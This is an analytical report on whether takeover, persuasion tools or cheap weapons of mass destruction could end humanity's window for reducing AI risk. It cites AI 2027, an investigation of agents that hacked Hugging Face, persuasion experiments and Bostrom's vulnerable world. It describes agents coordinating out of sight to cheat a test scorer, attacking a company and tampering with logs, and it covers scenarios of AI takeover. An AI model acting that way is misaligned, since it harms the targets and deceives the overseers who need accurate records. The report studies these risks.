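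*AI 2027* does not recommend its slowdown ending either. Kokotajlo called it a "terrifying path" in his interview with Rodriguez. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes the decision harder by giving OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind, and it reconsiders whether the company could shut Agent-4 down so easily. The group would prefer to address competition long before any such vote. As Rodriguez and Cox describe its plan, the United States and China would make a verifiable deal to prevent runaway AI progress and keep the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as wanting the development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

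### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

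About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs.

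The incident is strong evidence of some of the capabilities that a takeover would require. Hundreds of agents worked together for days without permission and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. It is much weaker evidence of an intention to take over, because the agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to get a better score. An extract in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also shows one agent deciding not to participate because it considered the activity malicious.

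Such behaviour can be harmful even when the AI's goal is narrow. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 also likes succeeding at tasks and treats other requirements as annoying constraints. But it has a long-term plan to keep its influence by controlling its successor, and METR's explanation of the July attack doesn't require any such plan.

The attack doesn't meet the definition of a point of no return because, although AI caused it, it did not sharply and lastingly reduce people's ability to control AI. Afterwards, OpenAI could still let outsiders onto its premises, and they could examine the agents' transcripts and publish their findings. People could still discover the misbehaviour and decide how to respond, which is evidence that it was not yet too late to prevent a takeover. The attack may have increased the influence of people working on AI risk by giving them a striking example.

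The agents left tens of thousands of messages on the unauthorised board during several days of coordination, which investigators could read, but a more capable system that meant to stay hidden might leave much less. Even these records were not all reliable, since noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that she thought might be the last one people get.

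### Whether taking power would take years

Critics of takeover scenarios argue that intelligence alone would not give an AI system control of the world. New weapons need factories, materials and repeated testing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. An AI system would also need people to act for it, and political leaders have often won loyalty through personal presence as much as through clever arguments. A front man could betray it, and a government could freeze its money. On this view, people would have years to notice the attempt and stop it.

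Kokotajlo answers the physical part of the objection by arguing that AI systems could use existing factories and workers. He suggested to Rodriguez that AI systems could convert car factories to make robots and guide unskilled workers through each task by phone. *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. It acknowledges that the conversion in its scenario is faster than any in history, and attributes the speed to superhuman AI directing the whole process, an ability its critics doubt.

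The dispute about factories matters less for the point of no return than for the date of the takeover. Even in *AI 2027*, the AI systems need more than two years after December 2027 to build up enough physical power. They spend that time working with governments, which give them money, land and permission. Agent-5 doesn't need a secret bank account or a front man while officials trust its advice. Kokotajlo made a similar point in 2020, suggesting that a single AI costing a million dollars a day to run could become the power behind a political faction.

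The objection does show that an AI system would depend on people's cooperation for a long time. People could still stop the system by withdrawing that cooperation, though doing so might cause great harm. A forecaster who expects deployment to be the point of no return must therefore explain why people would keep cooperating. They might do so because the system controls the evidence they see, or because they fear a foreign rival. Without such a reason, a slow route to physical power would leave people years after deployment to prevent a takeover.

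### Whether people would correct failures first

AI systems may fail visibly while they are still too weak to take over, which would give developers a chance to learn and improve their methods. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, because a serious failure came to light and outsiders studied it and published a report about six weeks later. If each failure leads to a better safety method, the chances in the later rows of the table should rise over time.

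But people can notice a failure without correcting it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers identify the danger, but the committee votes against them. OpenBrain's quick fixes then make matters worse, because the committee takes the absence of warning signs as evidence of safety. A developer that repeatedly changes an AI system until its tests find nothing wrong may have made the system safe or only made its faults harder to detect.

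After the July attack, METR asked for investigations that could tell these possibilities apart. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address its causes. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access. Some readers of the original investigation had already criticised OpenAI's terms as too restrictive, and one wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and independence as the US transport safety board has after an accident.

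Whether a developer can stop to investigate a system without losing its lead depends on how long the investigation takes and how far ahead the developer is. A company a year ahead of its rivals could spend three months investigating and stay ahead. OpenBrain is two months ahead, so it would have to give up its lead or keep using the system before it knew what was wrong.

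## Judging whether persuasion tools could close the window

Persuasion tools could close the window without any AI system trying to take control, because most plans to reduce AI risk depend on persuading someone, such as an executive to delay a product or a government to agree to a treaty. Kokotajlo described this trigger in *Persuasion Tools*, which he posted on LessWrong on 20 November 2020, a month after his post on the point of no return. He labelled it speculation.

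### The argument of November 2020

Kokotajlo gives six examples of persuasion tools. Analysers extend what political campaigns already do with focus groups and tests of rival messages. Feeders are the recommendation and search algorithms that choose what people read. Chatbots talk to people directly, and their owners could retrain them to promote a government or an ideology. A coach reads a conversation and advises a human persuader on what to say next. Drugs might make someone suggestible enough for a coach or chatbot to persuade them. The last is the "Imperius curse", an input that makes its target accept a belief or agree to a request, named after a Harry Potter spell. Kokotajlo presumed that it would not work on people. It might work on AI systems, because an attacker who stole a copy of one could experiment on it until something worked.

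He then argued that these tools might improve faster than people's defences against them. They depend on data and AI, which were both advancing quickly, and none of them needs AI with general human-level ability. He also thought the tools had a lot of room to improve. A persuasion strategy with many steps may work only after someone has refined it on thousands of similar people. No human persuader has had that much practice, but a company with records of millions of conversations has. In the past, people gradually learned to see through propaganda, while propagandists learned slowly from poor evidence about what had worked. The new tools could learn continuously from the whole population.

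Small improvements in persuasion could matter a lot because messages spread from person to person. If each reader becomes 10 per cent more likely to pass a message on, by the tenth step it reaches about 2.6 times as many people (1.1 to the tenth power).

Kokotajlo expected political and religious movements to use the tools to recruit outsiders and keep their own members loyal. A large movement has more money and data, so it can build better tools and grow larger still. He predicted fewer, more powerful ideologies, each with fewer internal splits. A reader replied that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became "stickier", or harder to leave, which would also make reasonable debate more difficult. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number.

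Even a modest decline would matter for AI risk because a society that is worse at solving problems in general will also be worse at noticing and solving this one. Kokotajlo thought a decline would be almost as bad if it affected only the people working on AI risk, or only the officials and companies they hope to convince.

Worse public debate also delays efforts to reduce AI risk. Suppose a campaign to license advanced AI would take four years and the window closes in five. If worse debate makes the campaign take 30 per cent longer, it will succeed only after 5.2 years, when it is too late.

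Kokotajlo expected AI persuasion tools to improve slowly and gradually, and defences to improve too, so that collective epistemology would get worse but not massively so. He had not ruled out something more extreme, especially in a slow takeoff, and he gave a 5 per cent probability that the problem was even more important than AI alignment. When a reader asked which defences he had in mind, he mentioned Wikipedia and the searchable record of online conversations. He also mentioned debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other, though he wasn't confident that it would work.

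The post's full title asks whether persuasion tools could bring about an "AI takeover without AGI or agency". Another reader pointed out that the post instead describes either a factor that makes catastrophe more likely or a way for some people to gain power over others. Kokotajlo replied that the phrase was a mistake in retrospect. He thought he had meant it to refer to his October post, in which a takeover is only the most prominent way to reach the point of no return. Forecasters should therefore keep the probability that persuasion tools close the window separate from the probability of a takeover.

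### Karnofsky's objection

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubted that persuasion tools could close the window. He and Kokotajlo discussed the likelihood of various routes to the point of no return in the comments on *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021). On 18 January 2022 he wrote that there was already plenty of ideological strife and public confusion, so somewhat more would not be decisive. The tools would have to be far better than anything that could build a following like that of QAnon, the American conspiracy movement, and get "more than half the population to take whatever actions one wants". Karnofsky thought this would probably require advances in neuroscience. An AI system capable of those advances would be dangerous anyway, so persuasion would add little as a separate trigger.

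Kokotajlo replied that he had something more mundane in mind. He expected propaganda and censorship to become cheaper and more effective, which would intensify ideological strife. People who want to reduce AI risk have to convince governments and technology companies to deal with an unfamiliar problem, and he thought their chances would fall quickly as strife grew inside those institutions. As evidence, he pointed out that existing confusion had already made the response to COVID-19 worse.

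Karnofsky and Kokotajlo were describing different thresholds. Controlling a country by persuasion may require Karnofsky's majority, but stopping a safety measure requires only enough people to block it. If a treaty needs 60 per cent of a legislature and has 63 per cent, an opponent can defeat it by changing the minds of 4 per cent of the members. The AI point of no return is defined only by whether a group has lost its influence, so Kokotajlo is right on this point that the threshold is lower than Karnofsky's.

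Karnofsky returned to the subject on 31 March 2022 with a better argument. He imagined charting how easily key parts of society could recognise and handle a difficult new problem, from the dawn of civilisation onward. He guessed that the line would rise and fall chaotically, and that nobody could easily have predicted how any one technology would affect it. People applying the reasoning that makes AI persuasion seem decisive would also have expected a point of no return from radio, television and the internet.

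Kokotajlo accepted that the line would go up and down, but he thought a forecast was still possible because propaganda and censorship were becoming cheaper and he saw no opposing force of similar strength. When asked which development had been most likely to transform public debate, he guessed that the internet and large-scale data came first and AI language models second, ahead of radio and television. He added that most of the improvement in propaganda would come from sources other than AI, which counts against his case for an *AI* point of no return.

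The ups and downs matter because a point of no return has to last. Societies have recovered from very bad periods of propaganda, including totalitarian ones. Kokotajlo can answer that recovery might take decades and that AI may not leave that much time. On that view, a temporary decline would be enough if it came in the few years when governments had to act. This is plausible, but it means that persuasion tools alone would not close the window, because the decline would also have to coincide with those years.

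Karnofsky also doubted the mechanism. He argued that most media companies try to hold people's attention, which is easier to measure than changes of opinion and pays for itself. Persuasion that changes people deeply, he said, usually needs an immersive setting, such as a religious upbringing, while most other persuasion gets people who were nearly indifferent to do something easy, such as vote or post a comment. Kokotajlo called these good points and said he wished there were more research.

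### Persuading only the people who decide

Reassuring the handful of people in charge could be enough to close the window, as Kokotajlo argued about takeovers. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on LessWrong, extends this argument to AI systems only a little more persuasive than people. An AI system could back several ambitious human proxies and put more effort into those who made progress. An obvious first target would be the head of an AI company, who probably already expects AI to turn out well and is proud of helping to create it. The company's models write code for much of the world's software and talk to almost a billion people, so whoever controlled its leader would have enormous reach.

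In a small group, modest persuasion can also have a large effect. Suppose nine people decide by majority vote whether to pause a dangerous AI system, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of voting to pause. The group then has a 73 per cent chance of pausing. If a persuader lowers each member's chance by 10 percentage points, to 50 per cent, the group's chance falls by 23 points, also to 50 per cent.

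The essay's evidence is weaker than its argument. It cites people who ruined their lives after forming delusions in long conversations with chatbots, but concedes that they are probably more mentally ill than average. One commenter pointed out that cult leaders such as Charles Manson used drugs and power games as well as words, and that evolution may have made people unusually good at persuasion, leaving AI less room to surpass them. The essay's historical examples of dictators show that a person can take over a state, but not that an adviser could reliably choose and steer such a person.

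Another commenter asked what a highly persuasive AI would do with power if it could not yet run a civilisation without people. Someone replied that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, get robots built faster and take over later. Convincing everyone could already be a point of no return, as in Kokotajlo's example of the defective safety method.

A small group is also easier to protect than a population, because its members can employ advisers to check claims and can hear from critics in person.

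### What AI persuaders have achieved in experiments

In 2020 the argument was mostly guesswork about future chatbots, but researchers have since tested real ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, then rated the statement again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted ratings by 11.8 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

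These experiments also bear on Kokotajlo's claim that there was a lot of room for growth. Hackenburg and colleagues report that giving the models personal information about each participant added only 0.4 points to the 8.5-point effect they had without it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

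Learning from past conversations helped more. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second AI model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, then had it choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Kokotajlo imagined a similar kind of refinement. The method added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for two open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8 for models that companies had already trained extensively. It made a small open model as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuader therefore does not need the largest AI systems, so one faction is less likely to be able to keep the best tools to itself.

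Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue in the listener's moral terms, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. The best approach in these tests was to supply a great deal of information, unlike the tools Kokotajlo had imagined, which would fluster people and then soothe them.

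A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text, for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

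| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation or selection | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | Top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

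AI beat the debaters even though they included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them eight hours with a training tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The tool resembles Kokotajlo's coach, except that the debaters used it before the conversation instead of during it. They improved by 1.0 point, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

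AI's advantage over trained debaters seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and reply speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person and the AI by 21p. This is evidence that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think, but these donations are much smaller sacrifices than Karnofsky's threshold would require.

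Most of the effect did not last. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

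Elections are a harder test, because voters usually have firm opinions about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. More than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100, then spent about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured one of them. Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him. According to a summary of the paper, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

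For comparison, the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. The two figures measure different things, since a voter can feel four points warmer towards a candidate and still vote against him.

The same experiment is some evidence against the idea that persuasion tools will entrench factions. Chatbots that supported a person's preferred candidate had little effect, while those that supported the opponent made people less hostile to the opponent. But Kokotajlo expected movements to use the tools on their own members to make them more committed. A six-minute conversation is a poor test of that, because someone who already rates a candidate 95 out of 100 can't go much higher, and a movement would have years to persuade its members.

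### Correction, accuracy and exposure

AI persuasion can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies by Thomas Costello and co-authors. In the first, from 2024, which included a follow-up after two months, conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In the second, from 2026, language models convinced people to believe conspiracy theories. The effect of AI persuasion on a society therefore depends on who uses it and for what.

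AI might also improve discussions between people. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, though neither changed their policy positions. This result is more relevant to collective epistemology than a change of opinion would be, because people who will listen to their opponents are more likely to learn that they are wrong.

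Distrust weakens AI's ability to correct people. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation, under instructions not to invent evidence. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Such scepticism would protect people from propaganda, but it would also stop them from accepting sound corrections. If everyone dismissed unfamiliar arguments, warning people about AI would be as hard as manipulating them.

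Accuracy is a serious weakness of these tools. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot false claims, because the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Science News reports that chatbots arguing for the right were more prone to misinformation than those arguing for the left.

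The models behind these figures were instructed to persuade, so the figures don't show how accurate chatbots are in ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Luettgau et al. (2026), which found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as their own internet searches did. False information from AI does harm overall only if it is worse than what people would otherwise encounter, and much human campaigning is already selective or misleading.

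Outside experiments, people may have few long conversations with an AI that is trying to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to obtain otherwise. If a campaign persuaded 2 per cent of adults to have such a conversation, and 1.9 points of the effect remained months later, the average adult would have moved by 0.04 points. If half of all adults had the conversation, the average shift would be about 1 point, which could decide a close vote.

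The larger figure is less far-fetched for a company whose chatbot people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and the developers decide which positions the models will argue for. Political campaigns and covert influence operations also reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. None of this shows how many opinions have changed. But a chatbot that slightly favoured its developer's view of AI regulation could reach far more people than any campaign, and critics would struggle to rebut it in each conversation.

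### From one conversation to a society's ability to correct itself

The experiments measured how far one person's attitude moved after one conversation or, in some cases, a few. Someone who changes their mind about a policy may still be able to change it back when better evidence appears. Persuasion tools would close the window only if a society lost much of its ability to discover and correct mistakes about AI, and did not regain it while people could still reduce the risk.

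A simple model shows what is missing. Suppose that each year a fraction *m* of the people who don't hold some false belief adopt it, and a fraction *c* of those who hold it give it up. The share of people who hold the belief will settle at

m / (m + c)

If *m* is 10 per cent and *c* is 30 per cent, a quarter of the population will hold the belief. If AI doubles *m* alone, the share rises to 40 per cent. If it doubles both, the share stays at a quarter, because the new tools correct the mistake as much as they spread it. Most of the experiments show that AI can change beliefs in a chosen direction, but not what will happen to the ratio between *m* and *c*, on which the outcome depends.

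Persuasion tools could do the most lasting damage by lowering *c*, the share of believers who give up a false belief each year. Suppose people wrongly believe that alignment is solved, and an accident then stops anyone new from adopting that belief. If 30 per cent of believers give it up each year, their number will halve in about two years. If movements or companies have made the belief so hard to give up that only 5 per cent do so each year, halving will take more than thirteen years. Within a five-year window, society could still act on the accident in the first case, but probably not in the second.

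On present evidence, persuasion tools are more likely to slow efforts to reduce AI risk than to close the window on their own. AI is now better than skilled people at changing strangers' minds by text, which Karnofsky had no reason to expect in 2022. But the effects fade, both sides can use the tools, and no experiment has shown that they make a group less able to correct itself. Persuading a few decision-makers is a greater danger, because it could succeed within weeks, leaving less time for the effect to fade. Direct evidence is also weakest for this case, because the experiments tested members of the public who had nothing at stake. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew more about an issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0), so expertise may offer only limited protection.

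Better measurements would start with the effect of repeated conversations. If the 1.9 points that remain after several months add up, ten conversations could leave a shift of 19 points, but if they don't, ten will have about the same effect as one. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on this. An experiment could give participants weekly conversations for a year, some with an AI that supports their own side and some with AIs from both sides. It should record what they think at the end and whether they are still willing to read opposing evidence.

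Researchers could also test groups instead of individuals. They might ask panels of officials or company staff to judge whether a fictional AI system was safe, have an AI argue for the wrong answer in half of the panels, and then release evidence that settled the question. They could measure how much longer the panels that heard the AI took to correct their mistake, and how many never did. To measure the sticky beliefs Kokotajlo describes, researchers could repeat the test with panels that had used a one-sided AI adviser for months.

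Outside the laboratory, researchers would need to track how long legislatures, newspapers and AI companies take to drop a claim about AI after good evidence has refuted it. To separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary politics, they would also need AI companies' records of how often chatbots discuss such claims and which side the chatbots favour. They would have to begin soon, because once most people discuss politics with chatbots, it will be too late to collect a baseline for comparison.

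## Judging whether cheap weapons of mass destruction could close the window

Cheap weapons of mass destruction could close the window for reducing AI risk within weeks, even if no AI system seeks power and no one changes their mind about AI. An attack could destroy institutions that AI risk work relies on, and it could also frighten governments into measures that shut everyone else out of decisions. Kokotajlo took the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

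### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, so only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and no government could have taken away all the glass and metal. Bostrom expects that many cities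 would have been destroyed, some by people who only wanted to see what would happen.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

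Weak global governance makes the other two conditions worse. If one attacker could start a pandemic that kills billions, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful state. Even a state that watched its own citizens perfectly would be at risk from a neighbour that did not.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Why they do it |
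|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Individuals and small groups | A few of them want destruction |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Powerful states | Each fears that the other will strike first |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Vast numbers of ordinary people | Each gains from an act that does slight harm |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Scientists who mean no harm | They have overlooked a hidden danger |

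Cheap weapons are a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligent AI could instead be Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead. A weapon can be Type 1 even if it isn't very easy to make, provided it does enough harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a biological agent able to kill billions with the same effort, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Discussion of this trigger therefore focuses mostly on biology.

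### Kokotajlo's comparison with economic growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that causing an existential catastrophe may be easier or quicker than speeding up world economic growth. Faster growth would require many businesses to adopt AI, while a catastrophe may require only one group to succeed once. He wrote in 2020 that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe but none could speed up world growth.

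"Dozens" seems high, since there are nine nuclear states and Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war this century at only one in a thousand. The comparison still works with a much smaller number. A bigger problem is that states have had nuclear weapons for decades without destroying civilisation, so the ability to cause a catastrophe doesn't close the window unless someone uses it, on purpose or by accident.

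Kokotajlo also considered AI systems that might have reason to cause a catastrophe. A system that expected people to replace it with one that had other goals might decide that destroying the world was its best option. Another might use the threat of catastrophe as blackmail, or have a way to survive and rebuild. These scenarios remain speculative. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (2026) reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. The available evidence is about people who use AI for help with such projects.

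### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose that *n* actors can build a weapon of mass destruction and that each has a probability *p* of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 in 100,000, the results are as follows:

| Actors able to use the weapon | Chance of at least one use in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
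| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The yearly risk in this example rises from 0.01 to 9.5 per cent only because a thousand times as many people have the weapon, not because anyone becomes more violent. If AI was the reason they had it, nearly all of the 9.5 per cent would count as AI-induced.

The formula assumes that all the actors are equally likely to use the weapon and that they decide independently. The first assumption matters little if the average chance per actor stays the same. If one of the 10,000 actors had a 10 per cent chance of using the weapon and the others had none, the chance that at least one would use it would be 10 per cent instead of 9.5.

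The assumption that the actors are independent matters more. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a single defence, such as checks on orders for dangerous materials, would stop all the actors for the whole decade. With 10,000 actors, the ten-year risk would fall from 63 to about 32 per cent, and it could never exceed 50 per cent however many actors there were. Copycats would also break the assumption, because one attack could lead to several, but they would not affect the chance of a first attack.

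The value of *p* is a guess, and experience suggests it may be too high for most people. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 (figures quoted in Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*). Ten years at that rate would produce about 1.3 million graduates. If all of them could build a biological weapon, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in a year, there would be about 13 attacks a year. But successful biological attacks are extremely rare, so either a biology degree is not enough to build such a weapon, or the chance per graduate is far below 1 in 100,000.

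David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, explains in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) that most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will supply the expertise. If it does, the people who gain that expertise would include some who are much more likely than the average biology graduate to use a weapon.

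Reducing the number of dangerous people helps most while they are still few. Halving their number from 1,000 cuts the ten-year risk from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent, but halving it from 100,000 leaves the risk above 99 per cent. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If 10,000 people are willing to attack, and the number needed is between one and 10,000, with each of the four tenfold ranges equally likely, then halving the attackers prevents devastation only when more than 5,000 are needed. The chance of that is 0.3 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) ÷ 4, or about 7.5 per cent.

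### Which attacks would close the window

An attack would not close the window if the world recovered from it. The attack might kill millions of people and delay work on AI risk by years, but the people doing that work could later regain their influence. They might end up with more influence than before if the attack made governments take warnings about AI more seriously.

Bostrom's hypothesis is about devastation, which has a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. He defines it as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than twice the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 flu combined. Humanity might still recover from that, and the disruption could also postpone an AI takeover. The hypothesis could therefore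 be true even if devastation is not a point of no return.

An existential catastrophe would close the window for everybody, but it is much harder to cause than mass death. A weapon would have to kill nearly everyone or leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild.

The response to an attack could also close the window, even if the attack killed relatively few people. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI algorithms check the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion. He adds that if a harmful ideology captured a world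 government, political progress might end for good.

Under permanent surveillance or emergency rule, campaigners and independent researchers could lose nearly all their influence over AI. A government might classify research on dangerous AI capabilities as a security risk, or treat a protest outside a data centre as a terrorist threat. Government officials might gain influence, because a state with the power to watch everyone can also monitor all data centres. Such a response could therefore be a point of no return for outsiders, even if the state could still prevent an AI takeover.

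Temporary emergency powers would close the window only if they outlasted the time left to reduce AI risk. AI makes permanent powers more likely because it could watch everyone's recordings, a task for which no state could employ enough people. The loss of influence could therefore be AI-induced even if the attackers had never used AI.

Cheap weapons of mass destruction seem more likely to close the window through governments' response to attacks than through an existential catastrophe. The attacks would only have to frighten governments into keeping emergency powers, and they could do that while falling far short of Bostrom's standard for devastation. However, no source gives a probability for this, and governments might respond with narrower measures, such as stricter control of laboratories.

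Bostrom would like governments to prepare before a crisis, because a surveillance system would take years to build, and a blogger might publish a method for mass destruction and leave them only hours or days to react. He suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would be a step towards "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might be less dangerous than one begun in a panic. His argument depends on later governments respecting the system's safeguards.

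### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

Tests of knowledge suggest that AI could greatly help an untrained attacker. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that leading experts scored 22 per cent on average, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest AI models on their own 55 to 61 per cent. The novices with AI did slightly better than the experts but much worse than the models alone.

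In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 people could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them.

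The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial found no evidence that AI helped novices complete all three.

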